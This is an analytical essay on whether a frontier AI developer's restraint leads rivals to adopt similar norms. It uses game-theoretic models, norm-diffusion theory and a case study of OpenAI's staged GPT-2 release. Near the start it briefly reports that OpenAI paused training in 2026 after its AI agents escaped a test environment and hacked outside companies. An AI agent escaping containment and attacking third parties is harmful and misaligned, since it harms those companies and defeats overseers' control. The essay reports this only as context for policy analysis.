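# Whether One AI Developer's Restraint Sets Norms That Rivals Adopt

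## What is the first-mover argument, and what would count as evidence for it?

A small number of companies, known as frontier developers, train artificial intelligence (AI) models that are at or near the highest capability of the time. In the United States they include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI, and Chinese companies such as Alibaba compete with them. Some leaders and researchers at these companies believe the technology could do catastrophic harm, and many people inside and outside the companies have urged restraint.

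Restraint means forgoing, delaying or limiting something that a developer could do and would gain from, such as a training run, a release or a contract. In the summer of 2026, for example, OpenAI paused model training after its AI agents escaped a test environment and hacked outside companies, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

The first-mover argument holds that one developer's restraint is worth what the developer gives up, because it leads rivals to adopt the same restraint. It is a reply to developers' common objection that if they hold back, a rival will build the same thing anyway.

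### "Someone else will build it"

The first-mover argument is a reply to the reasoning "If I don't do it, someone else will," which is older than AI. The philosopher Jonathan Glover (1975) examined this reasoning as a general moral argument. He observed that most people are reluctant to take it seriously, but that anyone who judges actions mainly by their consequences will find it very hard to dispute.

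Applied to AI, the argument is that if one developer declines to build or release something, a rival will do it instead. Restraint would therefore change nothing except who leads, so the developer would lose its position without protecting anyone.

People who argue this way have different rivals in mind. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent means China. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes him as saying, "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause". The more than 1,200 employees of AI companies who signed a petition in July 2026 had other AI companies in mind. They wanted governments to make a slowdown possible, and said that "intense competitive pressure" kept any one lab from slowing alone. If the rival is also more careless, the argument implies that restraint does active harm. Katja Grace, a researcher who is critical of the argument, described this version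 in Time, writing that if a safer lab pauses, the future may end up in the hands of a more reckless one. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes the same concern, that after a lone pause "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace".

The first-mover reply is that the opening step is wrong, because a rival that is able and tempted to go ahead may still not do so if the first developer holds back.

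How plausible the first-mover argument is depends on what rivals want. Connor Martin writes in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* that the companies see a prisoner's dilemma, in which neither will slow down without assurance that the other won't take advantage. In a strict, one-off prisoner's dilemma, such assurance would be useless, because each side does better by pressing on, whatever the other does. If a company would rather slow down provided that its rivals did too, the situation is closer to what game theorists call a stag hunt, and a credible first step could matter a good deal. Public statements don't settle which game the companies are in, since a company has reason to sound willing to slow down in either.

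Anthropic has adopted the first-mover argument. Anthropic (2026) later wrote that when it published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in September 2023, it hoped other companies would introduce similar policies. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), calls the wider strategy a "race to the top" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. But in an earlier essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic to admitting outside evaluators on its own, while saying that limits on the speed of progress need coordination across the industry. The argument may well hold only for restraints that burden a developer little.

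### Reasons for restraint that need no norm

Other replies to "someone else will build it" are easy to confuse with the first-mover reply. One is that delay has value even if the rival eventually builds it, because safety work takes time, a point Joe Carlsmith stresses in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*. Another is that rivals may have their own reasons to stop. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), a game-theoretic paper about states, concludes that a moratorium on superintelligence is not necessarily against a state's self-interest. Dave Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, also denies that anything about AI's future is inevitable, but he wants regulation to change what companies do and doubts that the industry should police itself.

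A model by the economist Li Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, helps to separate these effects. Three identical labs each choose how much of their computing power to spend on making models more capable. A faster lab has better odds of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any lab ruins all three. When the labs race, each spends 50 percent on capability research and the chance of catastrophe is 75 percent. Gan takes the 75 percent from a published scenario and does not offer it as an estimate. If one lab alone cuts its share to 0.06 percent, the level that would be best for the three jointly, its rivals cut theirs from 50 to 35 percent and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57 percent. A rule holding all three labs to 0.06 percent would lower it to 6 percent.

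Most of the gain from the lone lab's restraint comes from the reduction in its own hazard. Each lab in the model contributes a third of the industry's hazard, so by Gan's formula the chance of catastrophe would drop to about 61 percent even if the other two never slowed. This assumes that a lab's share of the hazard disappears when it slows down. Anyone who thinks rivals would take over its staff and customers, and so add that hazard back, will not accept this assumption.

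Nor do rivals always slow. For a small restraint, starting from an even race, Gan finds that they slow only if

Π / B > N(N − 2),

where Π is the value of the prize, B is what each lab keeps if there is no catastrophe, whoever wins, and N is the number of labs. If the ratio is smaller, they speed up. With three labs the prize has to be worth more than three times B, and with four labs more than eight times. No norm enters into any of this. The rivals are responding to changed odds, so even a real slowdown by a rival is not by itself evidence that the first mover set a norm.

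### Training, release and law

A developer trains a model by adjusting a very large set of internal numbers, called parameters or weights, until its output improves. Pretraining is the first and largest stage, in which a language model learns to predict text. Later stages make it useful as an assistant or an agent. Training takes compute (chips, data centres and electricity) that the company could instead use to serve customers or study safety. A developer can hold back by limiting the release of a finished model, which outsiders usually see, or by slowing or skipping a training run, which they seldom see.

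Most leading American developers sell access to their models through an app or a programming interface and keep the weights on machines they control, so they can refuse a request, cut off a user or withdraw the model. Other developers publish the weights, which anyone can then download and modify and nobody can recall. This matters for the first-mover argument because one company that publishes the weights of a dangerous model can undo the restraint of every company that held back a similar one.

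A company's promise also differs from a law. The RSP is a frontier safety framework, a company's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do when it finds them. Anthropic wrote it voluntarily and can rewrite it. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, is also voluntary, and Gan notes that it sets no penalties. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act are state laws that require frontier developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risk. Such laws bind even companies that would not have followed another company's example. In June 2026, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quoted OpenAI's view that "democratic governments — not private companies acting alone" must ultimately determine the rules.

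### How norms spread, and how organisations fake them

A norm is a standard of conduct that members of a group follow partly because they expect each other to follow it, such as the rule that armies spare enemy medical staff. *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, by the political scientists Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink (1998), gives the standard account of how norms spread. It divides a norm's life into three stages. In the first, emergence, committed advocates persuade some members of the group to adopt the norm. Many norms never get further. If enough members join, the norm passes a tipping point and cascades, which means that others adopt it faster and under less pressure at home, because they want to belong, to look legitimate or to be well thought of. Women's suffrage, for example, took from 1848 to 1930 to reach twenty states, and then some forty-eight more adopted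 it in twenty years. In the last stage, internalisation, people follow the norm without discussing it.

Finnemore and Sikkink wrote about states, so their theory needs some care when applied to half a dozen companies. They suggest that norms rarely reach a tipping point before a third of states have adopted them, but a third of six companies is only two. Their other condition, that critical members adopt the norm, applies better to AI companies. A member is critical if the norm's purpose fails without it, and almost every frontier developer meets that standard.

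A norm can also be detected when someone breaks it, because the violator may feel obliged to explain why. The United States felt this obligation when it went on using land mines in South Korea, and it would have had no need to explain itself without an emerging norm against mines. A rival that releases a risky model and defends the decision at length may therefore be better evidence of a norm than one that says nothing.

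A practice can also spread because it makes organisations look proper, whether or not it helps with their work. The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued in *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977) that organisations often adopt policies and offices for this reason, and called the resulting gap between formal structure and daily activity decoupling. Organisations in one industry come to look alike on paper while their practice varies, and inspection becomes ceremonial. This need not be fraud, since the people involved may be acting in good faith.

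The same distinction applies to developers. Adoption in form means a rival publishes or says something like the original without changing its conduct. For example, it might issue a safety policy with the same headings but ship its next model on the date it had already planned. Adoption in substance means the rival gives up something it would otherwise have done, such as by holding back a finished model for two months because a safeguard in its policy is not ready.

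### Five tests

Five questions can be put to any case in which one developer held back first.

1. Did rivals act after the first mover?
2. Did they act because of it, and not because of a shared cause such as government pressure?
3. Does the copy have the same content?
4. Did it ever cost the copier anything?
5. Did it last?

Adoption dates are the easiest evidence to check, but they can make a first mover's influence look larger or smaller than it was. Anthropic reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months of the first RSP. They could have imitated it quickly, or all three companies could have been drafting at the same time and Anthropic finished first. A lack of followers in the early years proves little, because a norm can spread slowly at first, as women's suffrage did. And if a rival quietly drops a training run, outsiders have no date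 to check.

Cause is much harder to establish. Holden Karnofsky recalls in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that he worked in 2023 with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to develop and pitch the idea behind such policies. If several companies heard the same pitch, their policies might resemble each other even if none had copied another. Frightening events can have the same effect by alarming every company at once. The best evidence would be a rival that names the first mover as its reason, or one that follows without any shared pressure. But this standard can be too strict, because a first mover can also influence rivals indirectly. If legislators write its policy into law and rivals then comply, the government is the immediate cause, but the first mover's example contributed.

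Comparing the content of a rival's policy with the original avoids counting every document with "safety" in its title as a success. But decoupling would also produce a close match in wording, so a match cannot show adoption in substance. The original may also be vague. Anthropic left the higher levels of its first policy largely undefined, and a rival that copied those parts would have committed itself to very little. A rival's policy may also differ from the original because it improves on it.

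Whether a commitment has made a company give something up comes closest to showing if the company adopted it in substance or only in form, but often it has not yet done so. A promise to stop training when safeguards are not ready doesn't require a delay until a model needs safeguards the company lacks. Until then, a sincere promise and an empty one look the same. Even a rule that never forces a delay may be working, if the company prepared its safeguards early to avoid one. And when a delay does happen, the company may credit its safety policy for a postponement it needed for commercial or technical reasons.

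Duration can also mislead, because a rule may last for years only because nothing has tested it, or end early when the danger it addressed turns out to be small. Retreats also matter because rivals may copy them. When Anthropic loosened its policy in February 2026, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, raised the concern that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. If rivals did relax because Anthropic had, that would be evidence against the norm's durability, but also evidence that they follow the first mover.

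## By what routes could one developer's restraint change what rivals do?

Amodei calls Anthropic's strategy a "race to the top", a play on the older idea of a race to the bottom. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) describes how a race to the bottom could happen in AI. One company spends less on safety and security so it can move faster. Its rivals then expect to fall behind, so they cut their own spending to keep up, and the cuts can continue until even winning is barely worth it.

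Amodei thinks competition can also push companies toward responsible behavior. In November 2026 he wrote that the race to the top means "showing by example that responsible practices are possible" and relying on market-like forces to bring the rest of the industry along, not rushing to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI. He compares these forces to Adam Smith's invisible hand and thinks people underestimate them because nobody directs them.

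This account combines several causes, and some of them apply only to restraint that costs a company little.

### Proof that a safeguard works

A developer may leave out a safeguard because it expects the safeguard to fail or to spoil the product. That expectation becomes harder to defend if a competitor installs the safeguard and keeps its customers. In 2025, at the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, Amodei said Anthropic believed it could stop future models from helping with a narrow range of weapons-related tasks without making them less commercially viable. If Anthropic succeeded, rivals would have less reason to leave out similar safeguards.

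Rivals can learn what a safeguard costs by watching a developer adopt it, which should encourage them if it turns out to be cheap but may discourage them if it is expensive. Anthropic held back the first version of Claude, its chatbot, for roughly six months around the time OpenAI released ChatGPT. A race began anyway, and according to TIME's *Inside Anthropic* the decision probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars. Rivals could hardly have taken this as proof that they could afford to wait. Amodei told the magazine that he suspected the decision was right, but that it was "not totally clear-cut".

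### Methods that rivals can reuse

A first mover can make caution easier for rivals by publishing its methods. Anthropic published its work on mechanistic interpretability, which tries to understand what goes on inside a model, and on constitutional AI, which trains a model to follow a written set of principles. Fortune (2025) reports that Amodei regards this research as a public good. Rivals can use it without repeating the years of work behind it. But publishing research is a different sacrifice from holding back a product, and a company that adopts the published methods may still refuse to delay its own products.

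Better safety methods can encourage rivals to go faster. In one example from Gan's model, safety research starts producing 25 percent more knowledge per month at every lab. If the labs kept their old pace, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 63 percent. Instead, they increase the share of computing power they use for capability research from 50 to 61 percent, and the chance falls only to 66 percent. Sharing methods still lowers the risk in this example, but the faster pace cancels about a quarter of the reduction.

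### Recruits and staff

Amodei's favourite evidence comes from hiring. He writes that many people joined Anthropic because it was known for some responsible practice, which he calls X. When such candidates accept an offer, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that X was the reason. After a few have done this, he says, the other companies "almost without fail" become much more interested in X.

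One developer's restraint could plausibly spread through hiring, because frontier developers compete for the same researchers and have reason to copy practices that attract them. Dario Amodei described a similar process for interpretability research in a 2024 Lex Fridman Podcast interview (*Transcript for Dario Amodei*). He said some companies started interpretability teams because Anthropic's work inspired them, and others because they did not want to look less responsible. He added that this copying takes away Anthropic's advantage, so the company has to find something new.

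It is unclear how much this evidence shows, because it comes from the head of the company it flatters, and becoming "more interested" in a practice could mean anything from starting a research team to adding a line to a job advertisement. The AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the dynamic but worries that candidates may cite X because they want to fit in at Anthropic. Rivals would then get a false idea of how much X matters to recruits, though they might still adopt it, at least until they noticed the mistake.

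Hiring can also weaken support for caution inside a rival, because the employees most likely to demand a safety practice are the most likely to leave for a company that has it. Amodei and his co-founders left OpenAI at the end of 2020 partly because they felt its leaders were not taking the dangers of AI seriously. Such departures show management that some employees care about safety, but they also leave fewer people inside the company to argue for it.

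### Customers, press and investors

Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, argues in *Anthropic’s Daniela Amodei Believes the Market Will Reward Safe AI* that companies that build their work around Anthropic's models know they make fewer things up and produce less harmful content, so these customers have little reason to choose a competitor that scores lower. She thinks Anthropic's products thereby set something like minimum safety standards for the market.

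This is convincing for faults that hurt the buyer, but much less so for restraint that protects people other than the buyer. A law firm gains from a model that invents fewer court cases, but it gains almost nothing when its supplier postpones a model that could help someone make a pathogen, and it may lose a tool it wanted. The press can supply some of the missing pressure, since no company wants to look careless compared with its rivals.

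Investors could push rivals toward restraint or away from it, since a disaster and a long delay would both cost them money. Karpf points out that Anthropic is itself preparing to sell shares to the public while advertising a potential market of $30 trillion. Shareholders attracted by that figure seem unlikely to insist that a rival sell less.

### Lawmakers

A company that already follows a practice gives lawmakers wording they can borrow and evidence that compliance is possible. It may also be more credible when it testifies. In July 2023, Amodei warned US senators that AI could cause large-scale destruction. Others, including OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, had given similar warnings, but TIME reports that many people in the AI-safety community found Amodei more credible, and links this to Anthropic's decision to withhold its chatbot.

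In 2026 Amodei used this route openly. He proposed federal legislation that would require risk assessments, audits, outside evaluators inside the companies and limits on speed, and he presented Anthropic's own voluntary steps as a start on complying with it. Anthropic had already committed to admitting evaluators, and the White House Accord later advocated similar steps across the industry. The order of events fits the theory, but the accord might have advocated evaluators anyway.

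The expected effect is positive, and it could be large because laws bind even unwilling rivals. But a voluntary practice can persuade lawmakers that they don't need to act, or they may enact the first developer's version, including its weak points, and consider the issue settled.

### "We will if you will"

A developer can also promise to hold back if its rivals do, which spares it from slowing down alone. But two companies can both make this promise in good faith and never slow down, because each is waiting for the other. One of them has to go first, or they need a way to start together.

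Labs that agree to slow down also need to keep to the agreement. In Gan's model, a voluntary pledge to work at the jointly best pace would not hold, because each lab would gain by speeding up again. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), which models firms that agree to pace themselves, finds that breaking the agreement becomes more attractive the longer a rival takes to respond, because the violator can build a larger lead. Secret training runs are therefore a greater threat to such agreements than early releases, which rivals notice the same day. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021) finds that, in its model, voluntary commitments lead to good outcomes when peers or an institution punish developers who break them.

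Some experimental evidence suggests that people respond to each other in the way conditional promises require. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had 338 participants play a race game in pairs. In each round, participants chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more but raised their own risk of a setback. The researchers expected a higher maximum risk to make people more careful, but found no significant difference between maximum risks of 60 and 90 percent. In an exploratory analysis, they found that participants chose unsafe development more often after their opponent had done so, with odds about 1.8 times as high in the fullest version of the analysis. Participants who had fallen behind also tended to take more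 risks.

People playing the game were more careful when their opponent was careful, which gives some reason to think that a developer's promise to show restraint if its rivals do could influence them. But the same tendency to match an opponent also spreads carelessness, and the company most likely to defect may be the one that is losing. Companies may also behave differently from the players, who were in a short game and had no shareholders to answer to.

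### Does the first mover have to lead?

Most of these effects are stronger when the first mover is ahead. Researchers want to work at the leading company, customers compare other products with its product, and nobody can dismiss its caution as an excuse for having nothing to release. Amodei agrees that in a race to the top, a leader "can pull others upward with more force". He also admits that being ahead speeds up the whole field, and calls this a real tension that Anthropic has handled imperfectly.

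Mowshowitz thinks the tension is a reason to doubt the strategy. He argues that Anthropic is racing to build superintelligence so that it can also race to the top, and that this leads its rivals to do both. He considers Anthropic's idea of the top badly inadequate, so he thinks the strategy speeds up the race and gains too little safety in return. He also thinks a company doesn't have to lead, since it can set an example from second place.

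Amodei accepts that the strategy works to some extent for a company that is behind. The two sides dispute how much influence a company would lose by dropping to second, and how much its rivals would slow down if it did. Neither side offers a measurement. Amodei says that Anthropic has many times given up revenue or large parts of its lead, which would be odd if leading were all that mattered.

### How restraint can backfire

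The most obvious danger of restraint is that a rival takes the business a developer turns down. Constantin (2026), in *I take responsibility*, reports Amodei's statement that Anthropic turned away companies controlled by the People's Republic of China. A customer that Anthropic refuses can look for another supplier, and the supplier that accepts it earns money it can spend on its next model. The refusal may still achieve something if the substitute is worse. But it discourages rivals from following Anthropic's example, because it rewards the one that accepts the customer.

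Rivals may also see restraint as advertising. The interviewer at the Council on Foreign Relations told Amodei that a cynic would call Anthropic's mission "all marketing". Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos* reports that Altman made the charge about Claude Mythos, a model Anthropic described as exceptionally good at hacking. A developer that believes restraint is advertising has no reason to delay its own models. It could get the same publicity by issuing a grave warning and releasing the model on schedule, adopting restraint in form only.

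Altman runs Anthropic's main competitor, so he has reasons to play down its warnings. A warning can also be both good publicity and true. The cost of the restraint is a better test of the warning than the motive behind it. According to Constantin, Amodei says that Anthropic held Mythos back for four months. That is a long time to forgo sales for publicity, though scarcity sometimes helps sell a product too.

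Critics also charge that safety talk is a bid to shut out competitors. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, responded to an essay by Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark by accusing the company of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as Axios' *New AI battle* (2025) reports. He meant that Anthropic was frightening the government into passing rules that suited the company. Fortune (2026) reports that Sacks was still making the accusation in August 2026, after he had left the post. If politicians believe it, they will distrust any rule modelled on Anthropic's practice, and rivals will have a respectable reason to oppose such rules.

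The suspicion that a leading developer asks for regulation out of self-interest has some basis. A rule that slows everyone equally preserves the leader's position, and compliance costs weigh most on small companies. Self-interest is harder to see in restraint that a company imposes only on itself, since this doesn't burden its competitors. A skeptic could reply that the company restrains itself to make its request for regulation credible.

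### Why one missing follower can stop the rest

Even if one developer's restraint moves some rivals, the others may not follow. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, by the sociologist Mark Granovetter (1978), examines situations such as riots and strikes, in which people decide whether to act partly by how many others already have. A person's threshold is the number of others who must act before that person does.

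Suppose six developers have thresholds of 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. The developer with threshold 0 adopts a restraint whatever the others do. The developer with threshold 1 then follows, which is enough for the developer with threshold 2, and so on until all six have adopted it. If the threshold of 1 were 2 instead, the average threshold would rise only from 2.5 to about 2.7, but nobody would follow the first developer, because each of the others would be waiting for at least two adopters.

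Granovetter concluded that it is risky to infer what individuals want from what the group does. After the change, an observer would see five companies ignoring a good example, although one more adopter would bring in all the rest. A first mover that fails to attract followers may therefore have come close to attracting them. It has the most influence if all its rivals have a threshold of 1, because none of them would start alone but all would follow a single example.

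People don't follow thresholds exactly. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, added a little randomness to each person's choice and found that outcomes depended less on small gaps between thresholds, because someone occasionally acted before their threshold was met. But the effects of chance were much stronger in large groups, so half a dozen AI companies can't rely on them.

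Macy and Evtushenko also let people drop out after joining. In the six-developer illustration, this makes the first mover important even after everyone has followed. If the first mover abandons the restraint, the developer with threshold 5 sees only four others still holding back and gives up too. The developer with threshold 4 then sees only three, and developers keep giving up until none is holding back.

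### When imitation matters most

The threshold model counts every company equally, but the effect of a delay also depends on how far apart the companies are. Suppose the leading developer has a model ready and holds it back for six weeks, and its nearest rival could release an equally capable model four weeks after the leader's original date. If the rival goes ahead, the world gets a model of that capability four weeks later than it otherwise would have. If the rival also waits six weeks, the delay is the full six weeks.

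| Rival's distance behind | Delay if the rival does not follow | Delay if it does | Added by imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks | 4 weeks | 6 weeks | 2 weeks |
| 1 week | 1 week | 6 weeks | 5 weeks |

If the leader waits D weeks and a rival L weeks behind does not, frontier progress is delayed by the smaller of D and L. If the rival also waits D weeks, the delay grows by D − L weeks, or not at all if L is greater than D. So a developer with a long lead can briefly delay the frontier without any norm, while in a close race almost all the benefit depends on the rival also waiting.

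Unfortunately, D − L is also the number of weeks the rival would spend in the lead if it refused to wait. A rival one week behind could be ahead for five weeks, and a rival four weeks behind for only two. A closer rival's cooperation is therefore worth more, but that rival also gains more by refusing. With several rivals, the nearest one that refuses limits how long the frontier is delayed. If a company one week behind waits but another three weeks behind does not, the frontier is delayed by three weeks.

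It can be hard to say how far behind a rival is. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a paper on restraint between countries, distinguishes two measures. The calendar lag is the time since the leader was where the rival is now, and the catch-up time is how long the leader could halt and still stay ahead. The two can differ because the rival learns from the leader's advances. If the leader stops training, the rival has less to learn from and may need more than four weeks to make up a four-week calendar lag. It may need less if it speeds up for a chance to take the lead.

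## What happened after OpenAI held back GPT-2?

OpenAI announced its language model GPT-2 in February 2019 but released it in stages over nine months because it feared misuse. AI researchers at the time normally published their trained models with their papers, so this was a visible break with custom. No law required, and no regulator asked, other developers to hold back their models, and several could build an equivalent within months. The case is therefore a fairly clean test of whether a first mover can set a norm.

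OpenAI wanted to set a norm by holding back GPT-2. *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's doctoral thesis on how AI researchers share their work, draws on 42 interviews with members of the field from 2019 to 2021. In one interview, a senior OpenAI employee said that withholding the model was partly symbolic. The employee said that if researchers did not start changing their publication habits while the change still seemed like "a big joke", they would not be ready five years later, when it would matter. OpenAI also wanted to speak before Google, whose researchers had just listed writing realistic long articles among the exciting uses of a related model. Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark, later of Anthropic, were among those who wrote OpenAI's announcement.

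### Four releases in nine months

OpenAI trained GPT-2 on 8 million web pages and made four versions, the largest with 1.5 billion parameters. Given a few lines about a herd of English-speaking unicorns in the Andes, it wrote a news story about their discovery that included a named biologist. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) warned that people could use such a model to write misleading news, impersonate others and produce spam or abuse in bulk.

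In February OpenAI therefore published only the smallest version, with 124 million parameters. It withheld the other three, along with the training code and data. It accepted that some researchers could reproduce the work, but hoped to limit how many did so at first and to give the field time for discussion.

OpenAI did not decide to release the rest in stages until May, when it published the 355-million-parameter version. It judged this version much less open to misuse than the largest one and believed many others could already train something similar. The gaps between releases would let people study each model before a bigger one came out. OpenAI also began sharing the larger versions privately with outside researchers.

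OpenAI then released the 774-million-parameter version in August, although some of the research favored holding it back. In one group of readers, 72 percent judged articles by GPT-2 credible, compared with 83 percent for real New York Times articles. A person had helped pick the GPT-2 samples, but OpenAI still said such results made it more cautious.

The apparent lack of misuse was more reassuring. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI monitored websites and anonymous forums with a history of disinformation and hate campaigns. Some people there discussed misusing GPT-2, but they showed little technical understanding, and the discussion had declined by mid-May. The researchers thought press coverage of the original announcement had prompted it. They acknowledged that governments and skilled criminals would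 be much harder to observe.

OpenAI published the full model in November. Readers had rated its writing 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, barely above the 6.72 for the version already available, so releasing it seemed to add little danger. Extremists could still adapt it, since researchers at the Middlebury Institute had trained versions that wrote propaganda for white supremacists, jihadists and others. But OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It acknowledged that other developers had released larger models since August, and said it had kept to its plan to give the field a complete test case. An OpenAI employee later admitted to Shevlane that the spread of similar models had contributed to the decision.

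None of this shows whether the delay prevented any harm. People may have done little with GPT-2 because they had only the smaller versions, or because even the full model was of little use to them. In *GPT-2 five years later*, Willison (2024) quotes Clark comparing forecasts of harm to bets on a financial market, where someone can be right about what will happen but wrong about when. Willison adds that by 2024 it cost about $20 to train a comparable model from scratch.

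### Hype or responsibility?

Academic researchers in the field reacted badly. The day after the announcement, Howard (2019) reported in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* that many thought the model was nothing special and that OpenAI was withholding it to get media attention. Anima Anandkumar, a machine-learning researcher, told OpenAI on Twitter, "What you are doing is opposite of open" (quoted in Packt Hub).

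Shevlane traces part of this hostility to the way researchers earn credit. A developer that calls its model dangerously capable also implies that it is a breakthrough, which sounds like a boast to people who have been making steady progress on the same problem. Noting that GPT-2 had beaten the previous record on a standard test by 0.8 points, one critic joked, "So it's dangerous now." Some researchers also resented that OpenAI had briefed journalists in advance. Others objected on practical grounds that only four partner groups could study the larger versions, so everyone else had to wait before testing them or building defences.

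According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, people who worked on AI policy mostly welcomed the decision as an attempt to develop norms for publishing risky research, even if GPT-2 itself was not especially risky. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* defended the decision, arguing that AI research can't progress sustainably unless researchers consider how people will misuse what they release. But most people in AI policy had no models to hold back. OpenAI needed the cooperation of those who did, and many of them were unconvinced.

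### The groups that followed

Some developers who were unconvinced by OpenAI's decision still followed its example. By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and several organisations had built systems that could train the full-size model or had discussed training larger ones. As far as OpenAI knew, none had published a model of that size. OpenAI concluded that coordination was "difficult, but possible".

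Hugging Face, then a company building a chatbot, trained its own version of GPT-2. In May it announced that it was aligning itself with OpenAI and would not release a bigger model until OpenAI did. AI21 Labs, an Israeli company, released only a 345-million-parameter version of its text generator. The company thought people overstated the danger of fake news and doubted that anyone could suppress the technology, but said it was following OpenAI's lead out of respect for colleagues who had thought hard about the question. These cases are about as strong as evidence of influence gets, because both companies named OpenAI as their reason and neither was under government pressure.

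However, they followed OpenAI's timetable more than a rule about dangerous models. A Hugging Face employee told Shevlane that releasing a large model first would have been unfair to OpenAI, because Hugging Face had borrowed so much from GPT-2. The company also assumed that OpenAI would release the full model soon. It waited a few months as a courtesy. Nobody had to decide what to do if OpenAI never released the model, or if waiting meant losing customers.

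NVIDIA, which makes the chips that most AI developers use, gave up even less by holding back. In August it described an 8.3-billion-parameter model, more than five times the size of GPT-2, and did not publish the weights. An OpenAI employee attributed this to fear of bad publicity. But NVIDIA did publish its code for training such models, which encouraged people to buy its chips more than publishing the weights would have.

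In late May, researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit laboratory, announced Grover, a model designed to write fake news so that they could learn to detect it. They withheld the largest version, as OpenAI had done with GPT-2. Rowan Zellers, the lead author, thought the greater danger lay in not releasing such models, because defenders could not study them, but he held back partly to avoid annoying colleagues who disagreed. He gave the weights to researchers who emailed him, after searching for their names on Google. The team also published its training code, which OpenAI had not done, and this gave outsiders much more of what they needed to build a large model themselves.

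Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Germany, gave up more than any of these companies, at least in his own view. In June he announced that he had replicated the full GPT-2 and would publish it unless someone changed his mind. He had spent about 200 hours on the project and used roughly $43,000 worth of computing, which Google provided free. OpenAI's secrecy was part of the attraction, and he told Shevlane that it was "much cooler to do something scary".

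Clark called Leahy and explained how propagandists might use the model, but Leahy still leaned towards publishing. A researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, then told him that GPT-2 itself would probably do little harm, but that developers would one day build much more dangerous systems and would need to feel free to take their time releasing them. The researcher saw OpenAI's delay as a chance to establish that norm. Leahy agreed at once. He did not want to become famous as the first person to go against it.

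In Leahy's case, unlike the others, the hope of creating a norm was plainly the deciding reason to withhold the model. But persuading him, a single student, took two private conversations, and he gave up less than he had first thought, because his model turned out to be much weaker than OpenAI's. In *Addendum*, his note on the model's performance, Leahy wrote that someone could still have used it as a shortcut to a better model, and that releasing it would have undermined his message.

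### The groups that published

Later in August two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published the weights of a full-size replica. *OpenGPT-2* argued that if two students with no experience of language modelling could do this with about $50,000 of computing, many others could too, and that defenders needed such models to detect machine-written text. The replica was built by adapting the code from Grover, so a team that had partly followed OpenAI's example supplied code that helped end the delay.

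The students had emailed some of GPT-2's authors for technical advice and received no reply. They never discussed their plans with OpenAI's policy staff, so the staff had no chance to give them the argument that had persuaded Leahy.

In September the software company Salesforce published CTRL, a 1.6-billion-parameter model that users could steer more easily than GPT-2. Ease of steering mattered because critics of OpenAI had said that GPT-2 was too hard to control to be much use for deception. Salesforce's researchers argued that voluntary moratoriums by scientists were an inadequate way to govern misuse. They also consulted the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings AI companies together with other organisations, and wrote at length about the ethics of the release.

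Finnemore and Sikkink suggest that a felt need to explain a violation is a sign of a norm. By that measure, OpenAI's restraint had some effect, since a year earlier Salesforce would have had little reason to justify publishing a model. But the review was thin. The Partnership supplied a list of questions, such as why the researchers might regret publishing a year later. Salesforce answered them privately and refused to show Shevlane the answers. The Partnership's staff did not recommend release and did not think it was their role to do so. Salesforce then published the whole model, an example of the gap between procedure and decision that Meyer and Rowan describe.

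The developers who were still withholding models soon released them. The Grover team released its largest model in September, explaining that several other large models were now public, and OpenAI followed in November. Both had a high threshold for restraint, meaning they were willing to hold back only while nearly everyone else did. Restraint began to break down when people who had never taken part in it released large models, not when OpenAI, the first to hold back, changed course.

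Google helped Leahy, the Brown students, the Grover team and Salesforce, who all trained their models on its cloud computing service. Google wanted researchers to get used to its own chips instead of NVIDIA's, and models like GPT-2 were a good advertisement for them. Gokaslan recalled that Google's team was happy to help but wanted the students to release their model quietly. Google's own researchers still observed the norm that its sales staff had helped others to break. In January 2020 they withheld the weights of a 2.6-billion-parameter chatbot, citing concerns about safety and bias.

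Shevlane calls the staged release a partial success, and estimates that it took about 4 to 7 months before a malicious actor could have downloaded something like the full GPT-2. The Brown students released a near-equivalent after 27 weeks, but OpenAI withheld the full model for 38, so anyone could download a close substitute during the last 11 weeks. To keep such a model unavailable for the whole period, OpenAI needed its rivals to wait too, including students with free computing time.

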